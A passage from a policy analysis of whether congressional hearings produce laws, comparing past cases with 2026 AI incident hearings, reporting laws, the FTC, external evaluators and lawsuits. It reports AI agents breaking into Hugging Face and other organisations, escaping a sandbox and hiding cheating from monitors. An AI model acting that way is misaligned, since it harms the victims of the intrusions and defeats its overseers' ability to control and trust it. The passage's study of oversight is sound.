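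To show that a hearing shaped a law, a researcher has to trace a provision to something the committee found. The evidence is strongest if the provision was missing from earlier drafts and nobody else had recommended it. A major accident usually leads to several investigations, so a committee may only be adopting what engineers or prosecutors have already proposed.

It is hardest to show that a hearing caused a law to pass, because that depends on what Congress would have done without the hearing. Good evidence would be that leaders scheduled a vote they had earlier refused, or that members changed their minds and cited the hearing. A hearing can also shape a law without causing it to pass, by supplying details for a bill that already had the votes. Public anger over the testimony might also push Congress to pass a bill written years before.

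### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee opened an investigation after the second crash. Its staff obtained about 600,000 pages of documents from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration and others, and interviewed dozens of current and former employees (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee also held five public hearings. The last was on 11 December 2019, nine months before the final report (Elias, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, 2021).

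On 27 December 2020, about 21 months after the second crash, the president signed a law changing how the FAA certifies aircraft. Several of its provisions match what the investigators found. For example, they found that Boeing had withheld test data showing that one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when software wrongly pushed the plane's nose down, while federal guidelines assume four seconds. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such systems, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

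The investigators also criticised the FAA for letting manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Some of those employees had failed to alert the FAA to safety problems. The law requires the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and forbids their managers from interfering with their work.

Some of these ideas also came from a group of experts appointed by the transport secretary, which recommended in January 2020 that these employees be completely independent in that role and that safety assessments pay more attention to human error. The penalties for withholding information look more like the House committee's contribution, since its staff had documented the concealment and prosecutors didn't charge Boeing with deceiving the FAA until January 2021, after the law had passed.

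The House Transportation Committee's *House T&I and Senate Commerce Committee Leaders Applaud Passage* (2020) includes different accounts of the law's origins from its sponsors. Peter DeFazio, the Democratic chair, called it the result of "nearly two years of intense investigation" by his committee. Sam Graves, the senior Republican, said it focused on "the aviation experts' recommendations". Each had a reason to favor his own account, because DeFazio had led the investigation and Democratic staff had written the report.

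It is less clear whether the investigation caused the law to pass. In 2018 Congress had told the FAA to certify aircraft faster and make full use of manufacturers' employees. The 2020 law repealed those instructions, and Elias attributes the reversal to the crashes. With 346 people dead and the plane grounded for 20 months, Congress would probably have passed some reform even without the investigation. The investigation more likely made the law stricter and more detailed. Leaders also helped the law pass by putting its text into a year-end spending bill that Congress had to pass.

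The law gave the FAA about two years to require manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety, but the agency didn't issue the final rule until April 2024, more than a year late.

### Tobacco

On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Henry Waxman, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, had held his first hearing on smoking and health in 1982, according to an interview with one of his former investigators by the Levin Center (2022), which promotes congressional oversight.

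The 1994 hearing embarrassed the executives. Members also pressured them into agreeing to hand over animal research, internal memoranda and other data, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. When one executive refused to provide trade secrets, members threatened him with a subpoena.

The subcommittee had little time to use that leverage. Republicans won the House that November, and Waxman lost his chairmanship. The Los Angeles Times' *GOP Wins Spell Brighter Days for Tobacco Firms* reported that the subcommittee now came under Thomas Bliley, the member of Congress who had received the most money from tobacco interests. Bliley was also a former mayor of Richmond, Virginia, where Philip Morris had great influence. In a 1995 speech in the Congressional Record, Waxman, who could no longer call Philip Morris employees as witnesses, complained that the company had refused almost all the documents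 he had requested a year earlier.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then tried to regulate tobacco without a new law. It began drafting rules in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the authority, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. The House passed a bill to grant that authority in July 2008 and again in April 2009, the second time by 298 votes to 112. The bill became law on 22 June 2009, more than 15 years after the executives testified.

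The statute's main purpose was to give the FDA the power the Court had said it lacked, so the ruling probably shaped the text more than the hearing did. But one provision closely resembles what Waxman's subcommittee had wanted. Manufacturers must disclose the contents of their products and their research on health effects, according to *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*. In 1994 the subcommittee had to threaten a subpoena to get such research. The hearing deserves only part of the credit for this provision, because leaks and lawsuits by the states had since made millions of pages of company documents public.

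The Levin Center's *New Portrait in Oversight Released* credits Waxman's investigation with helping save millions of people from tobacco-related disease. His persistence mattered, since he sponsored the final bill and chaired the committee that handled it. But elections had more to do with when the law passed. President George W. Bush's White House had threatened to veto the 2008 bill, while President Obama supported the 2009 one.

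By then Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, had also switched to supporting federal regulation, which made some health campaigners suspicious. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argued that the law let tobacco companies rehabilitate their image by describing their products as "FDA regulated". If that is right, the long delay also affected what the industry had to accept.

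### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train with eleven cars carrying hazardous materials derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Local officials later approved a controlled burn of toxic chemicals from five tank cars, which sent a dark cloud over the town. *The Railway Safety Act of 2023* (Office of Senator Casey, 2023) reports that no deaths or injuries resulted directly from the derailment, although residents still worry about its effects on their health.

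Senators from both parties had a rail safety bill ready within about a month of the Norfolk Southern derailment in Ohio. Three of the bill's sponsors explained it at a Senate hearing in March before the company's chief executive testified, according to the rail union SMART-TD (2023). The hearing therefore can't have inspired the bill, but it could have won votes for it.

Any support the rail safety bill gained from hearings was not enough to pass it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 10 May 2023 by only 16 votes to 11, with two Republicans, J. D. Vance and Eric Schmitt, in favor. FreightWaves' *Rail safety bill passes Senate committee amid GOP resistance* lists the cost of compliance and the size of train crews among the objections. The bill then stalled on the Senate floor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety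 Act* (2026) blames Republicans and railway executives. That account comes from the committee's Democrats, but the railway industry did oppose the bill.

In September 2023 Chris Deluzio, the Democrat who sponsored the House version, said that enough Republicans had signed on to pass it if every Democrat voted yes. House leaders never brought it to a vote. Committees held numerous hearings on the derailment (Progressive Railroading, *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*), but the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

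The Railway Safety Act was revived in 2026 mainly because the White House supported it. Vance, by then vice president, had co-sponsored the original bill. In May the House Transportation Committee voted 54–11 to add the measure to a large transport bill, according to *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His 'Railway Safety Act' Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* (Office of Congressman Chris Deluzio, 2026). The industry's trade association still objected, saying the package would raise costs with "no proven safety benefit", according to *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain* (Hurt, 2026).

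The larger bill then stalled too. In July, Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees highways, was leaning against adding rail safety to a temporary extension of existing transport law (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*). Congress passed a temporary extension in September that lasts until 11 December. Jeans-Gail (2026), in *Looking at the Midterm Elections Through a Transportation Lens*, expects another short extension after that. As of 6 December 2026, three years and ten months after the derailment, there is no sign of a rail safety law.

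### Social media

Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook first testified to Congress on 10 and 11 April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Committees have since held dozens of hearings on social media, but Congress has not passed a general law on online privacy or on how platforms treat children.

On the second day of Zuckerberg's testimony, President Trump signed a law on online sex trafficking that had come from the Backpage investigation, not from the testimony. Investigators published their findings in January 2017, and Rob Portman, the Republican who led the inquiry, introduced the Senate bill seven months later. The law closely followed the inquiry's subject, making it easier to sue and prosecute websites for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. The Senate passed the final version 97–2. But federal prosecutors had used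 existing laws to shut Backpage down five days before the signing, so an investigation can lead to a law that wasn't needed to act against its main target.

Hearings on children's safety have nearly led to a law several times. In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave a Senate subcommittee internal research on how Instagram could harm teenagers. Four months later the subcommittee's chair and ranking member, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate passed the act 91–3 as part of a larger bill six months after a January 2024 hearing with five chief executives, but the House never voted on it. Both chambers worked on new versions in 2026 but have apparently not agreed on a text.

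Haugen's documents almost certainly influenced what senators put into that bill. But they were not enough to get it taken up in the House, where technology companies lobbied hard and leaders worried about free speech.

#### The TikTok law

Congress moved much faster against TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified for about five hours before a hostile House committee on 23 March 2023. Thirteen months later, on 24 April 2024, President Biden signed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market.

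The hearing probably deserves only modest credit for the law. Two weeks before Chew appeared, senators had introduced a bill that would have allowed a ban, and it stalled after the hearing. The bill that became law was introduced on 5 March 2024. Two days later the House committee heard from security officials in a closed session and approved it 50–0, and the full House passed it within another week. The Senate hesitated until House leaders attached a revised version to a package of military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. Secret briefings and an aid package that many senators badly wanted to pass explain the speed better than a public hearing a year earlier.

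Even this law didn't work as written. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. A year after the ruling, a joint venture took over TikTok's American business, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20%.

### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Harm | Inquiry | Documents | Law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 deaths | House, 18 months | About 600,000 pages | Aircraft certification law, December 2020 | 21 months after the second crash |
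| Tobacco | Hundreds of thousands of deaths a year | House, from 1982, broken off after the 1994 election | Some research; Philip Morris withheld most of what Waxman requested | FDA authority over tobacco, June 2009 | 15 years after the 1994 hearing |
| Backpage | Sex trafficking, including of children | Senate, 2015 to January 2017 | More than a million pages | Online sex trafficking law, April 2018 | 15 months after the report |
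| TikTok | A feared risk to national security | House hearing in March 2023, later closed briefings | Mostly classified | Forced sale, April 2024 | 13 months after the hearing |
| East Palestine | Chemical release, no direct deaths | House and Senate hearings from March 2023 | Requested from railway companies | None | 3 years and 10 months so far |
| Children on social media | Suicides, exploitation | Dozens of hearings since 2018 | Mostly leaked by a former employee | No general law | More than 8 years so far |

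The link between inquiry and law is clearest in the Boeing and Backpage cases, where investigators had a very large number of documents. Such documents let a committee say exactly what went wrong, which makes it easier to write a specific remedy. But they don't seem necessary for passing a law, since Congress passed one on TikTok with little public evidence.

Boeing also had an existing regulator, the FAA, which already certified every airliner, so Congress could amend a system that broadly worked. The FDA existed too, but it needed a statute before it could regulate cigarettes. Yet Congress hasn't passed a rail safety law since the derailment, even though the rail industry has long had a federal safety regulator.

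Deaths probably make a law more likely when people can connect them with a particular decision. Relatives of the Boeing victims lobbied Congress throughout, and the leading Democrats on both committees thanked them when the law passed. Smoking killed far more people, but usually decades later and with no single event for the public to remember. Parents of children harmed by social media have lobbied just as hard as the Boeing families, but Congress has not yet passed a general law.

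Both parties supported all four laws, as expected, because a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate can seldom pass without support from both. Whether leaders also supported the bill is more informative, since the rail bill had sponsors from both parties from the start and still stalled.

The industry's position may matter more than any of these factors. Philip Morris wanted the tobacco bill, and Boeing could not easily resist reform while it needed the FAA's permission to return its plane to service. TikTok had few allies among American companies. The railways and the large social media companies, by contrast, had the money and motive to keep opposing legislation.

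Two of the four laws were also part of larger bills that Congress had strong reasons to pass. Supporters of rail safety legislation tried the same approach in 2026, but the transport bill they chose could be postponed.

These six well-known cases are not a representative sample, because laws that Congress passed after famous hearings are easier to find than bills that died after obscure ones. A proper test would cover every serious corporate accident over, say, 30 years and compare those that led to hearings with similar ones that did not. Feinstein made a similar comparison for federal agencies, but he measured whether problems recurred, not whether laws passed. The six cases can suggest what to look for in AI, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a hearing is to lead to a law.

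### How the AI hearings compare

The AI hearings of autumn 2026 lack most of these features. No committee has published internal documents about the intrusions from OpenAI or another frontier developer, though Hawley has requested some. If a committee obtained such documents, along with the transcripts that METR and Redwood Research studied, its work would resemble the Boeing investigation much more than the September hearing.

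The United States has no dedicated federal regulator for AI safety. The Commerce Department's testing centre relies on voluntary agreements, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces general consumer law. Before Congress could require something like the FAA's certification, it would have to decide which agency should run it and with what powers. The tobacco case shows the risk of leaving those powers unclear, because regulators spent years in court before learning that they needed a new statute.

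AI agents broke into companies' systems, but nobody is known to have died. That makes the intrusions more like the East Palestine derailment than the 737 MAX crashes, and a busy Senate leader can more easily postpone a bill that responds to them. The chatbot cases are closer to the 737 MAX crashes because they involve named children and grieving parents. The unanimous committee vote for the GUARD Act is consistent with that, though the full Senate has not yet voted on the bill.

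In the autumn of 2026 the Republican majority was divided between Hawley, who wanted liability, and the White House, which preferred voluntary commitments. Democrats won control of both chambers that November, and Jeans-Gail estimates that they will have 259 seats in the House and at least 54 in the Senate. They will be able to schedule votes on AI bills, but many of the remaining obstacles are in the Senate and the White House.

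With 54 senators, Democrats would need six Republicans to end debate on a bill. If the president vetoed it, they would need 67 senators and, if everyone voted, 290 House members to override him, including about 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Before the election, Trump threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress. A bill with his support would face a much lower barrier, as the rail bill did in the House committee. An AI provision in a spending or defence bill that he wanted to sign might also face a lower barrier.

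The developers' position is mixed. OpenAI says it wants a federal law that raises safety standards, and it was one of six companies that signed the White House commitment. Philip Morris's example suggests that industry support can help a law pass, but that legislators should check what the industry gets in return. OpenAI's response to Hawley's liability bill would be a better test of its position than its support for legislation in general.

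If Congress acted on the intrusions as quickly as it did after the second Boeing crash, it would pass a law around April 2028. That would be quick for Congress but late by the standards of an industry in which developers replace their models every few months.

### Do hearings delay laws?

Some critics argue that hearings make laws less likely. They assume that public anger would otherwise have forced Congress to act, and that a televised hearing satisfies enough of it for leaders to wait until people lose interest. If they are right, pressure for a bill should fall after the hearing, and leaders who might have scheduled a vote should stop planning one.

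Social media is the best case for the view that hearings take the place of laws, but the hearings there didn't make sponsors give up. Members have scolded chief executives for more than eight years, often to great publicity, without passing a general law. The Kids Online Safety Act still won 91 votes in the Senate six months after one of the angriest hearings, but stalled in the House. Companies would have lobbied and the two chambers would have disagreed even without hearings.

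Opposition from the railways and Republican senators is a simpler explanation than the hearings for the delay to the rail safety bill after East Palestine. Interest in rail safety faded after the 2023 hearings, which fits the objection, but interest in an accident fades anyway, and the bill's sponsors kept asking for a vote and reintroduced it twice. To show that the hearings caused the delay, critics would need evidence that leaders were ready to hold a vote and then decided the hearings had done enough.

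Defenders reply that hearings build the evidence and alliances that a later law needs. The Boeing and Backpage inquiries are their strongest examples. In March 2020, while still investigating Boeing, the House Transportation Committee (2020) announced that its leaders would introduce a bill to address the failures it had found. The Backpage inquiry's leader did the same a few months after his report. In both cases, the people who gathered the evidence also wrote legislation, and Congress passed a law within two years.

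Tobacco supports the reply more weakly. Waxman kept pursuing the issue, and in 2008 the House Oversight Committee, which he then chaired, presented the FDA bill as a major goal of his investigations. The known causes of delay were an election and a Supreme Court ruling, so there is little reason to blame the hearings. But 27 years passed between his first hearing and the law, and over that long a period almost any failed hearing can be described as preparation for a later success.

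A hearing can be convincingly credited with contributing to a later law only when that law visibly uses the hearing's work, for example by adopting its findings or draft text. Haugen's testimony has already influenced a bill in this way, but not yet a law. A future bill or law could still adopt the right to sue that Ohm proposed at the September 2026 hearing.

These cases support the claim that hearings help laws pass more than the claim that they delay them. Most of the help came from investigations that collected documents and whose leaders stayed on to write a bill. A committee that only questions witnesses for an afternoon can't expect the same result, but it probably isn't preventing a law either.

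## The costs of a public hearing and the other ways to investigate

A hearing can do harm even if it neither helps nor delays a law. Developers revealed much of what the public knows about the AI intrusions of 2026, and apparently no law made them do so. If a company that publishes its failures can expect to be called to testify in public, the next company may keep quiet. Congress would then have an afternoon of testimony but miss reports it would otherwise have read.

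### Whether hearings punish candour

Arnold and Llerena (2026), both at the Institute for Law & AI, warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that while reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

*The Courtesy Regime*, an essay by harmoniousdiscourse, gives an example from Britain. During an evaluation that began in late July 2026, government testers identified 19 unsanctioned events involving AI models. OpenAI said that its models were involved in two and that the rest came from another lab, which it did not name. OpenAI and Anthropic had just received bad press for disclosing break-ins, while the unnamed lab had received none. The example weakened on 5 August, when the Guardian connected both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with the British test. Five days later, House Democrats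 cited the article in their letter to Anthropic, which Rep. Greg Casar's office published.

#### Would the facts have come out anyway?

The public loses little from a company's silence if someone else would have revealed the same facts. In 2026, victims, evaluators and reporters all revealed some such facts.

In the largest case, the victim disclosed the break-in before the company responsible did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's systems, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* is therefore not quite right to say that the company responsible had disclosed every incident. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*,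 it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. Hugging Face had also gone to the police, who might eventually have traced the agents. So the public would have learned of the break-in without OpenAI's help, but perhaps not who was behind it.

In Anthropic's first three cases, two of the three organisations its models entered noticed nothing, according to harmoniousdiscourse. Probably nobody else would have found out if Anthropic hadn't gone through 141,006 old test runs and published the results.

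Reporters uncovered facts that OpenAI had not announced, including the disconnected monitoring that House Democrats asked about in August. Reuters also found a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But reporters need sources, and AI company employees have weak legal protection if they talk.

The objection is therefore much more persuasive for quiet intrusions than for conspicuous ones, and nobody outside the companies knows how common quiet intrusions are.

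#### What disclosure costs without a hearing

Committees have not singled out the most candid companies so far. House Democrats wrote to Anthropic 11 days after it disclosed its break-ins. But Sam Altman, whose company's agents had carried out the largest attack, was the only chief executive reported to have been invited to the September hearing. Meta confirmed its intrusion on 5 August and did not receive one of the House letters of 10 August, although Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that day.

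Companies that disclose AI incidents have more to fear from legal action than from congressional hearings, and would have good reasons to stay silent even if Congress never held another one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the OpenAI break-in, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. An article published by the AI Incident Database explains that plaintiffs can obtain a company's written account of what went wrong and use it against the company in court, so the companies that best understand AI failures have a reason not to document them.

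A hearing can add to those reasons or offset them. Suppose a company cares only about money. It will disclose an incident if

*p* × *C* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that somebody else will reveal the incident, *C* is what it costs the company to have hidden it, and *D* is the cost of disclosing it. With invented figures of $40 million for *C* and $10 million for *D*, the company discloses if the chance of exposure is above 25%. If disclosure also brings a hearing that costs the company $2 million, the threshold rises to 30%. But if committees treat concealment more harshly, and this adds $10 million to *C*, the threshold falls to 24% (12 divided by 50). A committee can therefore discourage or encourage disclosure, depending on how it treats companies that hid something.

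Some critics suspect that a company announcing that its model is too capable to contain is partly advertising the model. If they are right, disclosure harms the company less than it seems to, and the prospect of a hearing is less likely to discourage it. The public would also hear more about failures that make a model look impressive than about ordinary negligence.

#### What companies have done so far

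Anthropic's record is the nearest thing to a test of whether scrutiny from Congress discourages companies from disclosing incidents. In November 2025, within two weeks of Anthropic's report that spies had misused Claude, a House committee asked the company's chief executive to testify. Anthropic still published its own break-ins the following July, and another in September after House Democrats had written to it.

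One company's behavior can't settle whether the fear of a hearing discourages disclosure, especially when that company presents itself as unusually careful about safety. The effect could also be hard to see. A company that fears a summons could avoid discovering incidents by leaving its old test logs unread, or it could keep announcing incidents but give fewer details.

Public hearings could make developers less open about incidents, but there is no good evidence yet that they have. Committees could reduce the risk by first offering a private briefing to companies that promptly report their own incidents, and reserving the public summons for those that conceal an incident or refuse to hand over documents. They would still need an exception for serious harm. If an AI system killed people, few voters would accept a private briefing as sufficient, even if the developer had been quick to admit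 what happened.

### What mandatory reporting would change

If the law requires every developer to report serious incidents, a company that stays silent breaks the law, so the prospect of a hearing has much less effect on its decision to disclose. In principle, this is a good reply to the objection that hearings discourage disclosure, but the laws in force in the summer of 2026 did not clearly cover the break-ins.

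#### California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, an official from the governor's emergency services office, said at a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Because nobody was hurt, only the law's category for deceptive models could apply. To qualify, the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. In July, Arnold and Llerena found it uncertain whether the incident met each condition. Nobody outside OpenAI could yet tell whether its agents had tried to hide their actions. The exclusion for tests arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception. They thought the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to meet, since the break-in had caused limited financial harm and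 no injuries.

California's AI law excludes tests only if they are designed to bring out deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore seems to go too far in saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The evidence also changed after Snow spoke. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published a report on how the agents had hidden their cheating. It makes the deception condition much easier to meet, though the catastrophic risk condition is still open to dispute. Officials who judged the case on what they knew on 10 August would have had good reason to look at it again in September.

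The state might have learned little even from a report that the law clearly required. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a report must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. The public would not normally see such reports, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts them from California's public records law. State officials may pass them to the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Congress could learn of an incident this way, but a committee would probably need to ask for the details.

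SB 53, California's AI law, may change. When Newsom signed it, his office said a state department would recommend updates every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter bill but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out the law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

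#### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of the 2026 break-ins. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. IRMI explains that companies will have to report the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last detail matters because OpenAI's break-in began inside the company, with a model it had not released. But the act defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so it might not cover a similar break-in either.

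New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to enforce the act and to write rules that fill in its details, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce that duty on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public. A company must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and keep its documents for at least five years, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The deadlines match those in the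 EU's voluntary code of practice. This process is much closer to an investigation than California's short notice, but the reports go to European officials. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

#### What reporting laws leave to the company

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so a developer that never reviews its old tests may never have anything to report. If Anthropic had not reviewed its 141,006 test runs, it would not have filed a report even under a much broader definition of an incident. A reporting law would also need to require developers to monitor tests and keep the logs.

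Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping disclosure rules can be cumbersome and fail to produce useful information. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, and favoured a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

The summer of 2026 showed the risk of too narrow a definition, but Thierer's worry about useless paperwork is reasonable. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking for a little information about a wide range of incidents and much more about the worst. Companies could send a short notice while they deal with an incident and a full account later, and could report some events anonymously or in aggregate. That would answer much of Thierer's objection. Anonymity would also reduce the risk of lawsuits, but only when no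 victim is already known.

### Security and prosecutions

A public hearing may also spread information that helps attackers. Committees can easily limit this risk, because both chambers let them close a session when public testimony would endanger national security, and staff can hold private briefings without a vote. A televised session would have been a poor place, for example, to discuss the details of a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public when it and OpenAI briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff in April 2026. Anthropic was withholding the model because it was so good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

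Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, so a committee should close only the part of a hearing that requires secrecy. Senators can ask in public why OpenAI's managers resumed testing, and ask how the agents got in during a closed session. In the Hugging Face case, even discussing how the agents got in publicly would have added little danger, because both companies had already published technical accounts.

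Damage to a prosecution is rarer but harder to undo. In July 1987 Oliver North, a Marine officer who had worked for the National Security Council, testified on live television about secret arms sales to Iran and money sent to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress had given him immunity, so prosecutors could not use his testimony or any leads from it against him. They sealed the evidence they had already collected and tried to avoid news of the hearings. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989.

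The prosecutors had avoided North's testimony, but many of their witnesses had watched it. When the appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990, it required the government to show, line by line if necessary, that the testimony had not shaped what the witnesses said at his trial. The following year Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and a central witness, said that North's testimony had influenced his own, and prosecutors dropped the case.

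A committee investigating an AI developer can mostly avoid this problem by not granting immunity, since it can get the company's documents without doing so. If the committee thinks it needs an executive's testimony, it can ask prosecutors whether they expect to charge anyone and wait if they do. The wait might last years, and members would have to decide whether the answers were worth more than a possible conviction.

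Immunity of this kind doesn't protect a witness in civil cases. The Supreme Court held in *Sinclair v. United States* (1929) that a pending lawsuit doesn't excuse a witness from a hearing, but it will make the witness's lawyers more cautious. Hugging Face's chief executive could probably speak more freely than Altman because nobody was suing his company over the break-in.

### Five other ways to investigate

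Congress is only one of several bodies that can ask a developer what happened.

| Method | Who can compel answers | Technical skill | What the public sees | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional hearing | A committee, by subpoena | Usually limited | Testimony, sometimes documents and a report | A bill, a referral to prosecutors, or nothing |
| Accident board | The board, by subpoena | High, with permanent investigators | An evidence file and a report on the cause | Recommendations that nobody has to follow |
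| Incident-reporting law | A state or the EU, within the law's definitions | Varies between agencies | Little; California keeps reports confidential | Penalties for failing to report |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | The commission, with help from the courts | Some, mainly legal and economic | Usually nothing until it brings or settles a case | Orders, and sometimes penalties |
| External evaluators inside a developer | Nobody; the company must agree | Very high | A report, after any redactions | Whatever the company decides to change |
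| Civil lawsuit | The parties, through the court | Experts hired by each side | Court filings, except what a judge seals | Damages, an injunction or a private settlement |

#### An accident board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes, major train derailments and some other transport accidents. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and its staff includes engineers whose job is to investigate accidents. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write rules.

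Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create something similar for AI, as Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports. The federal body they propose could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. It would investigate only after a clear trigger, limit each investigation to that incident and protect some confidential information. In September 2026 they said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face break-in had needed OpenAI's consent.

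People suing for damages can't use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence, although they can use the underlying facts. This gives companies less reason to fight over the board's conclusions, and a similar rule for AI investigations would help with candour. The board also lets the company that made or operated the vehicle help gather facts, because that company often knows the equipment best. Critics think this gives companies too much influence, and the same worry would arise if OpenAI's engineers helped investigate OpenAI.

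The East Palestine derailment shows how an investigative board and Congress can divide the work. NTSB investigators traced the accident to an overheated wheel bearing and concluded in June 2024 that the deliberate burning of the train's chemicals had been unnecessary. Senators could not have established either point by each questioning the railway's chief executive for five minutes. But the investigation took 16 months, and Congress still hasn't passed a rail safety law.

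Evidence of an AI incident can disappear more easily than the wreckage of a crash, because a company can overwrite its logs or replace a model in the ordinary course of business. An AI board would therefore need a rule that developers preserve logs and models, and a reporting law so that it learned of incidents in time. Congress would also have to pass a statute to create the board, so for now it can't replace committee hearings.

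#### The Federal Trade Commission

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

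In about three months, the FTC had gone further towards compelling answers than any committee had publicly done. It can go to court itself to enforce a subpoena, without a floor vote. But its case must fit the law on unfair or deceptive practices. A case against a company that had knowingly made false promises to customers that its tests were safe would fit that law better than a case against one that was careless but had promised nothing.

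The public may wait years to learn what the FTC finds, or learn nothing if the commission closes the inquiry. But a congressional committee can ask the FTC for records the agency has collected. In the 1978 *Exxon* case, the oil companies failed to get a court to restrict that kind of sharing. A committee could avoid a long subpoena fight of its own by letting the FTC collect the documents first.

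#### External evaluators

METR and Redwood Research produced the best public account of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI set the terms of their investigation. According to Mission Local, they could examine 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the week Greenblatt described but still leaves out May. A committee would most want to know how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure, but the investigators agreed not to assess either.

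Developers have since given evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

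Companies can redact important evidence from outside assessments. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers can't judge it without seeing the evidence. A committee could ask to read the unredacted version in private.

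LaCasse reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked Congress at the September hearing to make such access compulsory. This would deal with the problem of consent. But Hobbhahn runs one of the few organisations that could do the work, so such a law would need rules on who chooses and pays the evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo proposed requiring developers to disclose their incident logs to third parties.

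#### Lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, alleging that it broke California's computer-access law. The group seeks no money, according to Liu, so OpenAI can't end the case by paying damages. If the case goes ahead, the group's lawyers could demand internal messages and question managers for hours under oath. A judge could punish a refusal without a vote in Congress.

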